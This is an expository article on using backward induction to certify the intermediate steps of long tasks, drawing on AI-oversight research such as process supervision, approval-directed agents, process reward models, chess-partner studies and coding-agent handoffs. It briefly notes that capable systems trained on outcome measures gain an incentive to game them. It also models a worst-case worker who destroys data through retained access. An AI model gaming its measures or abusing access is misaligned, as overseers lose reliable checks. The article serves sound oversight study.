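# Backward induction for checking the steps of a task the verifier cannot perform

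## Checking work one cannot do

Backward induction solves a problem with several steps by working out what would be right at the last step, using that answer to settle the step before it, and continuing back to the first. Game theorists use it to find winning strategies, and it can also help people supervise work they could not do themselves. Someone who can recognise a good result, and who has grounds to trust the worker to finish properly, can check a step partway through by asking whether the job would still end well from there. Much of the interest in this comes from artificial intelligence (AI), where people give systems long tasks and must then decide whether to accept work they could not have produced.

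The owner of a small hotel who cannot write code can still test the booking website she hired a developer to build. She books a room from her phone and waits for the confirmation. Then she tries to book the same room for the same night from a second phone. If the site accepts both bookings, she can tell without an engineer that it does not work. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei points out that a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but any layperson can quickly tell whether it is working.

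The developer is the *agent*, the person or system that performs the task one step at a time. The owner is the *verifier*, who must accept or reject the work but cannot perform the task. A *step* is one piece of the work, such as choosing a database or writing the routine that reserves a room. Each step leaves the task in some *state*, which is everything about the work and its surroundings that affects how the task can end. The website's state includes the code so far, the money left in the budget and any password the developer has kept for himself. The agent's *policy* is the learned or written rule it uses to choose the next step in each state. The *continuation* is all the steps after the one being checked. The owner's trial with the two phones is an *outcome check*, the verifier's test of the finished result.

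Checking can be easier than doing because the doer has to search. Wei points out that a person solving a Sudoku tries many candidates against the constraints, while a person checking one looks at a single filled grid. Cook (2024) observes in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that recovering two 1000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives the example of Go. No human player can tell the program AlphaZero what move to make next, but a computer can easily determine who won a finished game, and this was enough for AlphaZero to reach a superhuman level by playing against itself. The AI safety researcher Jan Leike notes in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that choosing the smartphone one prefers is much easier than building one.

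Checking is not always easier than doing. Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, that checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it, and that a new diet takes a moment to propose and years to test. The favourable examples are also a biased sample, since people tend to pick tasks whose results are easy to recognise. It is easy to write a program that halts, but no method can decide for every program whether it halts. The hotel owner has a milder version of this problem. She can confirm that the site takes bookings by making one, but she cannot confirm by using the site that a thief can't get at the card numbers, because that is a claim about every possible attack. Preparation helps somewhat. In Wei's example, a good set of test cases for a coding problem spares the checker from reading the code. But a method that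 relies on an outcome check will miss whatever that check misses.

### Why a test at the end is not enough

Suppose the site fails the test with the two phones. The fault could be in the database, the reservation routine, a payment page that holds the room too late, or two components that work separately but clash when combined. The owner knows only that the site failed, and she cannot tell which of the hundreds of decisions behind it to send back for correction.

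She has also learned it late. If the bad decision was the choice of database in the first week, all the work since then depends on it. Some steps can't be repaired. If a developer wiped the old reservation records while moving them to the new site, no later test will bring them back. Gneezy, Rustichini and Vostroknutov (2010), in *Experience and insight in the Race game*, describe the general pattern, in which a series of short-term choices that each looked reasonable leaves a person with only bad options. Their example is people who put off thinking about retirement savings until retirement is close.

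For other tasks, the verifier has no usable test of the final result either. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) cites designing a complicated transit system and managing the security of a large computer network as jobs that a human can neither perform nor judge as a whole.

Developers of AI systems face the owner's choice whenever they train one. In *outcome supervision*, a person or a program scores the final result, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely, including any bad ones that happened to do no harm. In *process supervision*, a person or a program judges the individual steps, and training favours the ones that got good marks. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, published by the research organisation Ought in 2022, describes the two as ends of a spectrum and gives the example of an AI adviser on business decisions. At the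 outcome end, the adviser learns from the returns on past trades, product launches and hires. At the process end, it imitates decisions that look good beforehand to a human supervisor who evaluates them with the help of AI tools. A system in between might imitate human decisions but use predicted long-term figures to choose among several that look equally good.

Process supervision does not specify what makes a step good. Backward induction provides one standard, and a children's game is enough to show how it works.

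### A counting game

Ferguson's *Game Theory* opens with a game played with a pile of 21 chips. Two players take turns removing one, two or three chips, and whoever takes the last chip wins. The game is easy to analyse by working backward from the end, but hard to analyse from the start because it can run in 223,317 different ways.

If one, two or three chips remain, the player to move takes them all and wins. If four remain, the player to move has to leave one, two or three, and then the opponent wins. So it is good to leave four. If five, six or seven remain, the player to move can leave four and therefore wins. If eight remain, the player to move has to leave five, six or seven, and the opponent can then leave four. So it is good to leave eight as well. The pattern repeats every four chips, because a player who has left a multiple of four can do so again by taking three chips if the opponent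 takes one, two if the opponent takes two, and one if the opponent takes three. With 21 chips, the first player should take one and leave 20.

Each stage of this reasoning uses only the stage before it. Once a spectator has established that leaving four chips wins, they can judge a move that leaves eight without thinking about the end of the game again. A spectator who can only see who took the last chip can therefore judge 20 through five short arguments (for 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20) instead of looking through 223,317 games.

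However, "leaving eight wins" means that it wins if the same player also answers the next move correctly. Say Ann leaves eight and her opponent takes two, so that six remain. Ann must now take two. If she takes three instead, her opponent takes the last three and wins. The same move to eight can therefore lead to a win or a loss, depending on what she does afterwards.

Gneezy and colleagues measured how often real players make mistakes. They had 72 people play an equivalent game, in which two players take turns advancing a marker by one to three places and the first to reach position 15 wins. Each pair played it 20 times. When a winning move was available, subjects missed it 33.1% of the time if it was equivalent to leaving twelve, 20.5% if it was equivalent to leaving eight, and 5.2% if it was equivalent to leaving four. Leaving twelve and leaving eight are equally good for a perfect player,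 but leaving eight was safer for the average subject, who then had to find only one more move that subjects got right about 95% of the time. After leaving twelve, a subject had to find two such moves, and if the errors are independent, the chance of finding both is 0.795 × 0.948, or about 75%. These figures include rounds in which the subjects were still learning, so practised players would do better. A verifier can therefore be right that leaving twelve is a winning move, even though the average subject would fail to complete the win about a quarter of the time without help from the opponent's mistakes.

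### The technique

The verifier certifies the last step if the finished work passes the outcome check. It certifies the step before that by asking whether the work would pass if the agent did the last step correctly. It continues this way back to the first step, each time assuming that the agent will do all the remaining steps correctly. If every step is certified and the agent does carry out the remaining steps correctly, the result passes. A short proof by induction makes this exact under stated premises.

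Although the justification starts from the last step, the hotel owner has to check the steps in the order the developer does them. She sees the database months before the payment page, so when she checks it she has to rely on an assumption about the later steps. She must judge whether this developer, starting from this database and working properly, will end up with a site that passes her tests. That is still hard for someone who cannot code, but it is easier than judging whether the database is well designed, because she can ask how the developer's earlier sites turned out when he began in the same way. If the developer is a program, she could also let it finish the site from that point and look at the result.

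When building the website, outside events take the place of the counting game's opponent. For example, a payment company may change its terms, or a browser update may break a page. A step should be certified only if a competent developer could handle such events from that point.

### Origins in writing on AI alignment

AI alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that do what people want of them. Paul Christiano's 2014 essay on approval-directed agents, available on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*, is an early proposal in the field for supervising single actions. Christiano imagines a human, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur pursues no other goal.

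Christiano acknowledged that Arthur acts only on what looks good to both himself and Hugh, so his decisions are no better than the weaker of the two could make. At chess he plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not actually be good. Christiano argued that it still makes sense for Hugh to rate moves rather than play them himself, because the rating is mostly hypothetical. Arthur predicts it, so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs. The imagined Hugh can also think about a decision for far longer than would be practical if he had to make it himself, with powerful computers and many assistants to help him. He can rate decisions in very fine detail, down to how a chess program explores lines of play. An approval-directed agent can also help oversee its more capable successor.

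Christiano wrote that Hugh should rate one action above another if he expects it to have better consequences. To form that expectation, Hugh has to assume something about what Arthur will do next. The scale of the ratings also matters. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing under him, and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, Arthur expects 0.99 for driving across and 0.01 for stopping, so he drives. Christiano suggested two remedies and thought Hugh should probably use both. Hugh can give crossing a high rating only when Arthur knows that the bridge is safe, and he can make the ratings follow the stakes, with a very low rating for driving onto a failing bridge and only a small penalty for too much caution. If stopping earned, say, 0.995 whatever the condition of the bridge, Arthur would stop. MONA,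 a recent descendant of the idea, is a training method that optimises single actions against a human's sense of whether they are good. David Lindner of Google DeepMind discussed it in an interview with Filan (2025).

Christiano and Dario Amodei took a different approach to tasks beyond human judgement in OpenAI's 2018 proposal for *iterated amplification*. Humans first teach a system very small tasks. They then break slightly larger tasks into pieces the system can already do, and use the assembled solutions to train it on the larger tasks directly. Like the counting game, the method starts from cases small enough to settle outright and builds each level on the one below. However, the pieces are parts of a problem and need not be successive steps in a piece of work. The evidence at the time was slight. The method was tested on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path in a graph,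 with an algorithm standing in for the human, and did about as well as ordinary training on the correct answers.

Ought made the general case for process supervision four years later, and credited Christiano and Jon Uesato with any new ideas in it. Its example was the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood the modules and the plan for deploying them, not because they had watched many such telescopes unfold. Ought wanted AI systems to earn trust in the same way, for two reasons. For long-range forecasting or policy, data on outcomes is "somewhere between expensive and impossible" to gather. And a capable system that learns from an outcome measure will eventually have an incentive to game it. The first reason seems harder to dispute, since training on the results of a thirty-year forecast would require waiting thirty years.

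Ought also conceded that training a whole system on one final metric will almost always do better on that metric, and that such systems had already displaced more structured ones in computer vision and language. Wei, writing after reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) had begun to work on many kinds of task, stated much the same observation as a rule that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. His conditions include checks that take seconds and can run on many solutions at once. A booking site with a good automatic test suite comes close to meeting them, but the thirty-year forecast does not, so its supervisor has little to judge besides the steps.

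## What it means for an intermediate step to be correct

Before a hotel's new website can open, the developer has to move the old reservation records into a new database. He can convert the only copy in place, row by row, into the format the new site reads, or he can copy everything first, convert the copy, and leave the original alone until the new site works.

Rewriting the records in place is quick and takes little work. The owner would score the result 100 if he finishes but 0 if he doesn't, because neither the old site nor the new one can read half-converted records. Copying the records first takes longer, and he has to enter some reservations twice because guests keep booking in the meantime. She would score that job 90 if he finishes and 50 if he abandons it, since the old site still runs.

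A second engineer reviewing the developer's work might find no mistake in either first step, because every command does what it should to the records as they stand. The engineer has then judged each step's *validity*, which is whether it is right given the steps before it, but not its *value*, which is how well the job is likely to end after it. Value depends on the rest of the work, and therefore on who will do it.

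### Checking a step against the ones before it

Ought's *Checking reasoning steps*, a chapter in a programming tutorial, tests validity in about the simplest possible way. In its example problem, Beth bakes eight dozen cookies and sixteen people share them equally. A four-step answer multiplies 4 by 2 to get eight dozen, multiplies 12 by 8 to get 96 cookies, divides by 16 to get 6, and gives 6 as the answer. A program then asks a language model whether each step is correct, "assuming all previous ones are correct". All four steps are correct, but the model gave them probabilities of only 0.76, 0.57, 0.51 and 0.83.

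Each figure assumes that the earlier steps are right, so multiplying the figures gives the chance that the whole argument is right, 0.18. This chance tends to fall as arguments get longer. If each of twenty steps has a 95% chance of being valid given the ones before, the chance that all of them are valid is only 36%.

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the correctness of a step relative to the steps before it. Its verifier takes a problem and a sequence of steps, and answers yes if the last step is a valid inference from the problem and the earlier steps, assuming those earlier steps are correct. The same definition can use a standard other than logical validity, such as whether an action is safe given the plan so far. If an earlier step is faulty, the verifier may give any answer. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues,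 2026) similarly looks only for the first faulty step, because what counts as correct may become ambiguous after it.

A definition of correctness that stops at the first error is of limited use to someone supervising a long job. Suppose the developer corrupted forty records last week and is now choosing between two ways of repairing them. The definition can't help the owner choose between the repairs. She can still use value, because she can ask how well the job is likely to end from any state, including a damaged database.

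### Valid steps that lead nowhere

All three first moves in the counting game are valid, but only taking one chip keeps a forced win. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of steps can meet their definition without making progress toward an answer. For example, a developer could list the contents of the old database a hundred times without making an error or getting any closer to finishing the task.

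Researchers who build *process reward models*, which are trained to score the steps of a solution, have tried to account for useless steps when labelling. The labelling rules of *VersaPRM* (2025) give the top grade only to steps that are both correct and insightful, and a middle grade to correct steps that add little, such as "Good job!" *PRMBench* (2025), a test for these models, has them score each step's validity and redundancy separately. These labels still don't fully capture a step's value. Under the *VersaPRM* rules, a logical approach can earn the top grade even if it leads in the wrong direction. Rewriting the hotel's records in place could lose every reservation, even though the step is neither faulty nor redundant.

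An invalid step can also come before a right answer. Suppose a solver of the cookie problem multiplies 12 by 8 and gets 86, then divides 86 by 16 and gets 6. Both steps are wrong, but the answer is right. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) lists detecting such coincidences as one purpose of scoring steps. *LeTS* (2025), which trains language models to search for information, describes the reverse, where a failed attempt contains correct substeps.

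How much a harmless mistake matters depends on what the verifier will use the judgement for. The two wrong steps don't matter if she only wants to know how many cookies each person gets, but if she is training a system that will do thousands of similar sums, accepting those steps rewards it for bad arithmetic. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue for some tolerance even in training, because a model may need to write simple, repetitive or even incorrect steps to discover an answer. They would score a step by how much it changes the chance of a correct answer, whether or not the step is mathematically right.

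The literature uses the same words for a step's validity and for its value, meaning the chance that the solution will reach the right answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a process reward model as estimating whether a step is "useful or correct", and then gives a formula for the probability that it is correct. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes two kinds of automated method as evaluating a step's correctness. One asks a language model to judge the step directly, and the other works backward from how solutions ended, which is closer to measuring value. Gadetsky and colleagues note the double usage and say that they mean validity. A score of 0.9 may therefore mean that a step is probably sound, or that the answer will probably be right. In the second case, the reader also has to know who was going to finish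 the solution.

### Who does the rest

Reinforcement learning has a standard notation for value that makes the finisher explicit. Q^π(s, a) is the expected score at the end of the task if the agent takes step *a* in state *s* and the policy π chooses every step after that. When the job can only end finished or unfinished, and the finisher has a chance *p* of completing it, the formula reduces to

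value = *p* × (score if finished) + (1 − *p*) × (score if unfinished).

With a perfect finisher, *p* is 1. Rewriting in place is then worth 100 and copying first is worth 90, so the owner should prefer rewriting in place.

This developer finishes 60% of the jobs he begins by rewriting in place and 90% of those he begins by copying. The gap is plausible because a rewrite that fails halfway damages the records he would need to start again, while he can throw away a bad copy and make another. Rewriting in place is now worth 0.6 × 100 = 60, and copying first is worth 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 50 = 86.

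The owner could also assume that she will have to take over the job herself. She can't convert a database, so she would have to stop the job after its first step. The outcome is then worth 0 if the developer began converting the database in place and 50 if he began with a copy.

Finally, she could assume that the developer will do his worst. If he began by editing the original in place, he can leave her with 0. If he began with a copy and still has the password to the original, he can delete both versions and also leave her with 0. If she revoked his access to the original as soon as he made the copy, the worst he can do is spoil the copy, and she keeps a working site worth 50.

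| Who does the rest | Rewrite in place | Copy first |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect finisher | 100 | 90 |
| The developer as he is | 60 | 86 |
| The owner, who can only stop the job | 0 | 50 |
| A developer who does his worst | 0 | 0, or 50 if he can't reach the original |

The ranking reverses between the first row and the second, and the developer doesn't have to be especially unreliable for this to happen. Assuming he is equally likely to finish whichever way he begins, rewriting in place is better only when his probability of finishing, *p*, is above 5/6, because only then does 100*p* exceed 90*p* + 50(1 − *p*). The expert's choice is therefore wrong for a developer who finishes four jobs in five.

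Assuming a perfect finisher can also hide bad steps. Setlur and colleagues consider a language model that restates the question in the middle of a solution. A very capable finisher will solve the problem with or without the restatement, so the useless step looks no different from a useful one. In their illustration, a strong finisher even succeeds after an incorrect step. A very weak finisher is no more informative, because it fails whatever step it starts from. They conclude that the best finisher for scoring steps has intermediate ability, and that it can sometimes be weaker than the system being trained.

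To use the row for the developer as he is, the owner needs to know how often he finishes, which she might learn from his earlier jobs. If he fails to finish by choice, she also faces the ethical question of whether to plan around that choice.

An agent's chance of finishing a task also depends on how it is supervised. Balcan and colleagues study a system that, after any correct sequence of steps, has at least some fixed chance of producing a correct next one. If that chance is 90% and the task has ten steps, the system may complete the task only 35% of the time on its own. If a perfect checker lets it try each step up to three times, it succeeds 99% of the time. A half-finished solution is therefore much more likely to be completed correctly if someone keeps checking the steps. Retrying works only for steps the agent can undo, so it would help a developer who had made a copy more than one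 who was overwriting the originals.

### Chess with a weaker partner

Human chess players have a version of the developer's problem, because they often take a move from a chess engine and then can't follow it up. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) studied this by pairing strong engines with weak ones in the same game. The weak partner was Maia, a program that imitates human players at roughly the 20th percentile of an online chess site. The standard strong engine was Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero that plays at a superhuman level.

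In the tag-team version, a coin toss before each move determines whether the strong engine or Maia, its weaker teammate, plays it, and the two can't consult. In the hand-and-brain version, the strong engine names a type of piece, such as a knight, and Maia chooses which knight to move and where. In both versions, the strong engine has to leave Maia in positions it can handle.

Hamade and colleagues built three replacements for Leela. The first searches ahead using only Maia's predictions and evaluations. The second, which they call the expector, works through the possible results of the next two coin tosses and picks the move with the best average chance of winning. In hand and brain, it averages over Maia's likely moves with each type of piece. The third is Leela retrained on games played by teams of Leela and Maia.

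All three engines beat Leela when each side had Maia as its weak partner. With a draw counting as half a win, the expector scored 66.5% in the tag-team game, the searching version of Maia 56.5%, and the retrained Leela 55%. In hand and brain, the searching version of Maia scored highest, at 60%, and the other two scored between 55% and 57%. Yet all three are much worse than Leela at ordinary chess. Playing alone against Leela, the searching version of Maia scored 0.5% and the tag-team expector 14%. Weakness alone did not help, since a team with a plain copy of Maia in place of the strong engine scored 7.5% in the tag-team game and 27.5% in hand and brain.

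In the expector's tag-team games, its moves gave up an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chance, slightly more than Leela's 1.16. But the Maia on the expector's side gave up 3.37 points per move, while the Maia on Leela's side gave up 4.21. Leela's moves were better if Leela was also going to play its side's next move, and Maia played that move about half the time.

Part of the expector's advantage came from setting traps for the opposing Maia, which has no counterpart in checking someone's work. When Hamade and colleagues tested the two effects separately, a version that only set traps scored 62.5%, and one that only tried to help its own partner scored 57%. The 57% is the fairer measure of how much a strong player gains by leaving a weak partner something it can finish.

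The gain also depends on knowing the partner. When the expector planned for Maia but was paired with Stockfish, a different engine weakened to about Maia's level, it scored only 44% against a team of Leela and the same partner, so it did worse than if it had not planned for a weak partner at all. Smaller mismatches did less damage. With imitations of 23 individual players as partners, an expector using a generic model of players at a similar level had a median score of 53.3% and clearly won in 18 of the 23 cases.

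All the partners in that study were programs, but *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) tried a related idea on people. It compared the move that Stockfish ranks best, assuming perfect play afterwards, with the move that gives the best expected result if a human of a certain strength plays the rest of the game. If an adviser can step in only once in a game, the second move is optimal by definition, provided the adviser's model of the player is accurate.

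Narayanan and colleagues ran simulations from 500,000 positions, with a model of human play finishing the games. For weak players (rated 800), advice fitted to the player raised the win rate by over two percentage points more than Stockfish's advice did. For strong players (rated 2400), the difference was only about 0.3 points. They then had 20 people play 600 games, each starting just after the adviser's move or the move a typical human would make. For players rated below 2000, the fitted advice did significantly better than Stockfish's, by more than 35 points at the lowest level. For the strongest players there was no difference. These gaps are much larger than a player would see in normal games, because they chose positions where their model predicted an advantage of at least 20 points.

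The advantage also disappeared when the adviser stepped in often. In simulation, Stockfish's moves became the better advice for players rated 2400 once the adviser replaced more than about 5% of their moves. For players rated 800, the fitted advice remained better until the adviser replaced about half of their moves. A forecast that assumes the human makes every later move is no longer accurate when the adviser makes many of them.

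### Handing over half-finished code

AI coding agents now allow a more direct test, because one model can take over another's files partway through a job. *AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested such handoffs with several current models. Working alone on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 87.6% of the time, and Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough to run on a workstation, succeeded 69.7%.

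Li and colleagues then restored Sol's files as they stood 30% of the way through its runs and had Qwen finish the tasks. Qwen succeeded in 69.7% of them when it could look up Sol's earlier work in a log, and in 64% when it received the earlier conversation directly. Sol had succeeded 87.6% of the time when continuing from the same files. The first 30% of Sol's work therefore helped Qwen no more than a fresh start. When Qwen took over after 75% of Sol's work, it succeeded in 77.5% of the tasks with the log and 83.2% with the conversation.

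In one task, for example, the agent had to fit peaks to measurements whose horizontal axis needed converting to a different scale. At the 30% mark, Sol had looked at the data but had not yet worked out the conversion. Qwen took over from there, fitted the peaks on the wrong scale and failed. At 45%, Sol had worked out the conversion and tested it, and Qwen finished the task from that point. The files at 30% were adequate for Sol, which went on to complete the task from them.

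Taking over unfinished work can even make a stronger model less likely to succeed than working alone. On DeepSWE, a set of long software engineering tasks, the model GLM-5.3 succeeded 61.1% of the time alone. When it took over from Qwen three-quarters of the way through, it succeeded 53.1% of the time with a log and 38.9% with Qwen's conversation. Sol's success rate fell less when it took over at the same point, from 68.1% alone to 67.3% with the log.

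Li and colleagues also trained a small model to decide when a stronger agent's work is ready to hand over. Its criteria are a working draft, some feedback from running or inspecting it, and remaining work that is mostly local repair or checking. The decision does not depend on which agent takes over. On DeepSWE, the model stopped Sol about a quarter of the way through on average. When GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, finished the work, the success rate was 67.3%, close to Sol's own 68.1%. Qwen reached 60.2% from the same points.

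## The inductive argument and its premises

In the handoff experiments, one model could complete a set of half-finished files and another could not. So a verifier who lists acceptable states has to specify who will continue from them. Once she has, a short induction shows that a task ends well if its states stay on the list.

Suppose the task takes T steps. Let s_0 be the starting state and s_t the state after step t, so that s_T is the finished result. Choose a policy π as the assumed continuation. G_T is the set of final states that pass the outcome check. The earlier sets follow one at a time, from the end to the beginning:

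G_t = all states from which π's next step leads into G_(t+1).

If outside events can affect where the step leads, the step must lead into G_(t+1) whichever of those events occur. The states in G_t are the *acceptable states* after step t, and a *certificate* is the verifier's conclusion that a step has led to an acceptable state.

The claim is that if the state after step t is in G_t and π chooses every later step, the result passes the outcome check. For t = T there are no later steps, and every state in G_T passes by definition. Suppose the claim is true for t + 1, and take any state in G_t. π's next step leads to a state in G_(t+1), from which the result passes by assumption. So the claim is also true for t and, by induction, for every step back to the start.

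In the counting game, π is the winning strategy, the opponent's moves are the outside events, and the acceptable states are the multiples of four.

A verifier who checks every step could reject a bad result with the last check alone. The earlier checks keep the task from reaching a state that can't lead to a good result, because from every acceptable state π has a step to another acceptable state. They also let the verifier stop early. If she has certified step 10 of 50 and π will choose the other 40, the result will pass without further checks. Until she stops, the agent can take any step that leads to an acceptable state, even one that π would never choose.

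### The same sets in programming and control

Computer scientists have used this construction for half a century to prove that programs work. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, defined the *weakest precondition* of a program for a desired result. It is the condition that holds in exactly those starting states from which the program is certain to finish with that result. He wrote it wp(S, R), for a program S and a result R. For two commands in a row, his rule is

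wp(S1; S2, R) = wp(S1, wp(S2, R)).

Suppose a program adds 3 to a number and then doubles it, and the result must be at least 20. The number must then be at least 10 before the doubling, and so at least 7 before the addition. If each command is one step of a task and R is the outcome check, these conditions describe the sets G_t.

Dijkstra's longer example is a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two positive numbers, the largest number that divides both. It repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. From 84 and 36, it goes to 48 and 36, then 12 and 36, then 12 and 24, then 12 and 12, so the answer is 12. Every pair has the same greatest common divisor as the original pair, because subtracting one number from the other doesn't change it. Dijkstra called a condition that stays true after every step an *invariant*.

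Someone who doesn't know the greatest common divisor of 84 and 36 can still check this work by checking only the subtractions. Dijkstra likewise insisted that the program's test for whether to subtract must not contain the calculation of the greatest common divisor, "for that was the whole problem!" The invariant turns a question about a step's value (will this pair lead to the right answer?) into a question about its validity (is this subtraction right?). The checker needs the history of subtractions to answer the second question instead of the first. The pair 60 and 48 is also acceptable, because its greatest common divisor is 12, but a checker given only that pair would have to calculate the divisor to know this.

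An invariant doesn't rule out valid steps that make no progress. A program could swap 84 and 36 forever without changing their greatest common divisor. Dijkstra therefore also required a whole number that falls at every step and can't fall below zero. In a program that finds the divisor by repeated subtraction, the sum of the two numbers works, since each subtraction lowers it. Tony Hoare's earlier method, which Dijkstra credited as his inspiration, ruled out wrong results but allowed a program to run forever.

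Control engineers arrived at the same sets while studying how to steer a system to a target despite disturbances. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, treated the disturbances as the moves of an adversary. They worked backward from the target, finding at each step the states from which some available control leads into the next set, whatever the disturbance. They proved that a controller can guarantee reaching the target if and only if the system starts inside the set for the initial time. These sets assume the best possible controller, so they can be larger than the sets for a particular developer or program.

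### Small chances of failure

Few verifiers can be certain that a step leads to an acceptable state. Suppose that from any state in G_t, the next step lands outside G_(t+1) with probability at most η. If the task fails, some step must have been the first to leave the acceptable states. For each of the T steps, the chance that it was the first to do so is at most η, so the chance of failure is at most Tη.

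With T = 50 and η = 0.01, the bound is 0.5. Lowering it to 0.05 for the same T requires an η of at most 0.001, or one failure in a thousand.

*A program logic for union bounds* (2016) builds this sum into a system for proving facts about programs that use random numbers. Each statement has the form "if this condition holds beforehand, that condition fails afterwards with probability at most β". When one command follows another, their failure probabilities add, so a loop of at most k rounds, each failing with probability at most β, fails with probability at most kβ. *An Assertion-Based Program Logic for Probabilistic Programs* (2018) describes a main use of this logic as proving the accuracy of randomised algorithms, including those that interact with an adversary.

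If η holds from every acceptable state, as above, the chance of staying inside the sets throughout is at least (1 − η)^T. For 50 steps at 1% each, this limits the chance of failure to about 39%, slightly better than the 50% from the simple bound Tη. The difference matters more for long tasks. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of 100 steps with 99% accuracy each. All 100 are correct about 37% of the time, but Tη is 1, which guarantees nothing.

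The simple bound holds however the failures are related. Suppose each of 50 certificates is wrong on 1% of projects. If they are wrong on different projects, half of all projects contain a wrong certificate, which is the most the bound allows. If a single misreading of the specification makes all 50 wrong on the same projects, only 1% of projects contain a wrong certificate. A verifier who knows only the error rate of each check can't tell these cases apart, so she has to plan for 50%.

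### Nearly the best step

Results often vary in quality, so suppose the finished task has a score between 0 and 1. Let B_t(s) be the best expected score anyone could achieve from state s after step t, and let V_t(s) be the expected score if this agent takes the remaining steps. Assume that in every state, the agent's next step gives an expected score within ε of the best possible next step, if the agent takes all the later steps in either case. Let L_t be the largest gap between B_t(s) and V_t(s) over all states s.

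At the end there is nothing left to lose, so L_T = 0. At an earlier point, imagine that the agent takes the step a perfect agent would take and then carries on in its own way. It can expect at least B_t(s) − L_(t+1), because its later steps lose at most L_(t+1) from wherever that step leads. The step it really takes is at most ε worse. Hence

V_t(s) ≥ B_t(s) − L_(t+1) − ε, and so L_t ≤ L_(t+1) + ε.

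Each step back toward the start adds at most ε to the loss, so the total is at most Tε. For T = 50 and ε = 0.01, the bound is again 0.5.

An agent can lose as much as the bound allows. If a developer builds 50 pages and leaves a fault worth 0.01 on each, every page is within 0.01 of the best he could have done, but the site scores 0.5 instead of 1. If the steps have different limits, the bound is the sum of those limits. A verifier with little time can therefore check the steps where a mistake would lower the score most, and accept looser limits on the rest.

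The words "in every state" matter because a mistake in a state the developer never enters can still lower his score. Suppose he can begin in two ways. After the first, he finishes with a score of 0.6, the best possible from there. After the second, the best possible score is 0.9, but he would make a bad choice and score 0.5. Given his own later work, he is right to begin the first way. A verifier who compares his steps only in the states he passes through will therefore find no mistakes, even though he scores 0.3 below the best possible because of the bad choice he would have made after the second beginning.

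She would catch this if she compared his steps assuming a perfect finisher. The best possible score falls from 0.9 to 0.6 as soon as he begins the first way. The drops in this score along the path he takes add up, on average, to exactly his total loss, so she can ignore the states he never visits. But she has to know what a perfect finisher would achieve, and she can't learn that from a developer's track record.

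In practice, a verifier or agent chooses between steps by estimating their values. If each estimate is wrong by at most δ, the step with the highest estimate can be worse than the best step by up to 2δ. Suppose the best step is worth 0.81, another is worth 0.79, and both are estimated at 0.80. Each estimate is off by 0.01, and picking the second step loses 0.02. So ε = 2δ, and the total loss is at most 2Tδ. With 50 steps and δ = 0.01, this bound is 1, the whole range of the score. An error that raises every estimate by the same amount doesn't change the ranking, so it causes no loss when the steps are compared with each other. But it can change which steps are accepted if the verifier accepts any step above a fixed threshold.

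### Training the last step first

*Policy search by dynamic programming* (Bagnell, Kakade and colleagues, 2003) turned the induction into a training method. The developer guesses which states a good policy would be in at each step. The algorithm first finds a rule for the last step, choosing the one that scores best on average over the guessed states. It then finds a rule for the step before, judging each candidate by what happens when the rule already chosen takes the last step. It continues back to the first step in this way, keeping the rules for all later steps fixed.

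Bagnell and colleagues proved that if each rule is within ε of the best available on average, the finished policy's score falls short of any other policy it could have learned by at most Tε plus a penalty for a poor guess. The penalty at each step is the absolute difference between how often the guess and the other policy put the agent in a state, summed over all states, and the full penalty is the total over all steps. A penalty of 0.01 at each of 50 steps adds 0.5 to the possible loss. In the worst case, they note, the loss does depend on the mismatch this strongly. *Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis*, a web page on the history of such results, also credits John Langford and Bianca Zadrozny with a method in which an error of ε per step becomes Tε overall.

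Running the algorithm again can improve the guess. In one of Bagnell and colleagues' test mazes, the robot could sense only which directions were open, so different places looked the same. Starting from a guess that spread the robot evenly over the maze, the algorithm learned a policy that took 55 steps in total from all the starting points. Bagnell and colleagues then replaced the guess with the states that this policy visited and ran the algorithm again. The total fell to 48, compared with 39 for the best possible policy with unlimited memory. They report that repeating the procedure never makes the result worse.

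When the algorithm works from estimated values, their bound is also 2Tε, where ε is now the error in the estimates, plus the penalty for a poor guess. Their ε is an average over the guessed states, so keeping it small is easier than being accurate in every state, but the errors in a few states can still be large. A method that stores an estimated value for each state and trains the agent to go where the values are high sends the agent toward the states it has overrated. Bagnell and colleagues argue that their algorithm avoids this because it judges a step by what the later rules achieve when they run, rather than by a stored estimate.

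### Improving on the policy that finishes the trials

A *rollout* is a trial in which some policy completes the task from a given state. *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2019) describes a standard way to choose steps using rollouts. The method starts with any policy that can finish the task, called the base policy. In each state, it tries every possible next step, lets the base policy finish from there, and takes the step with the best average result. The resulting policy does at least as well on average as the base policy from every starting state.

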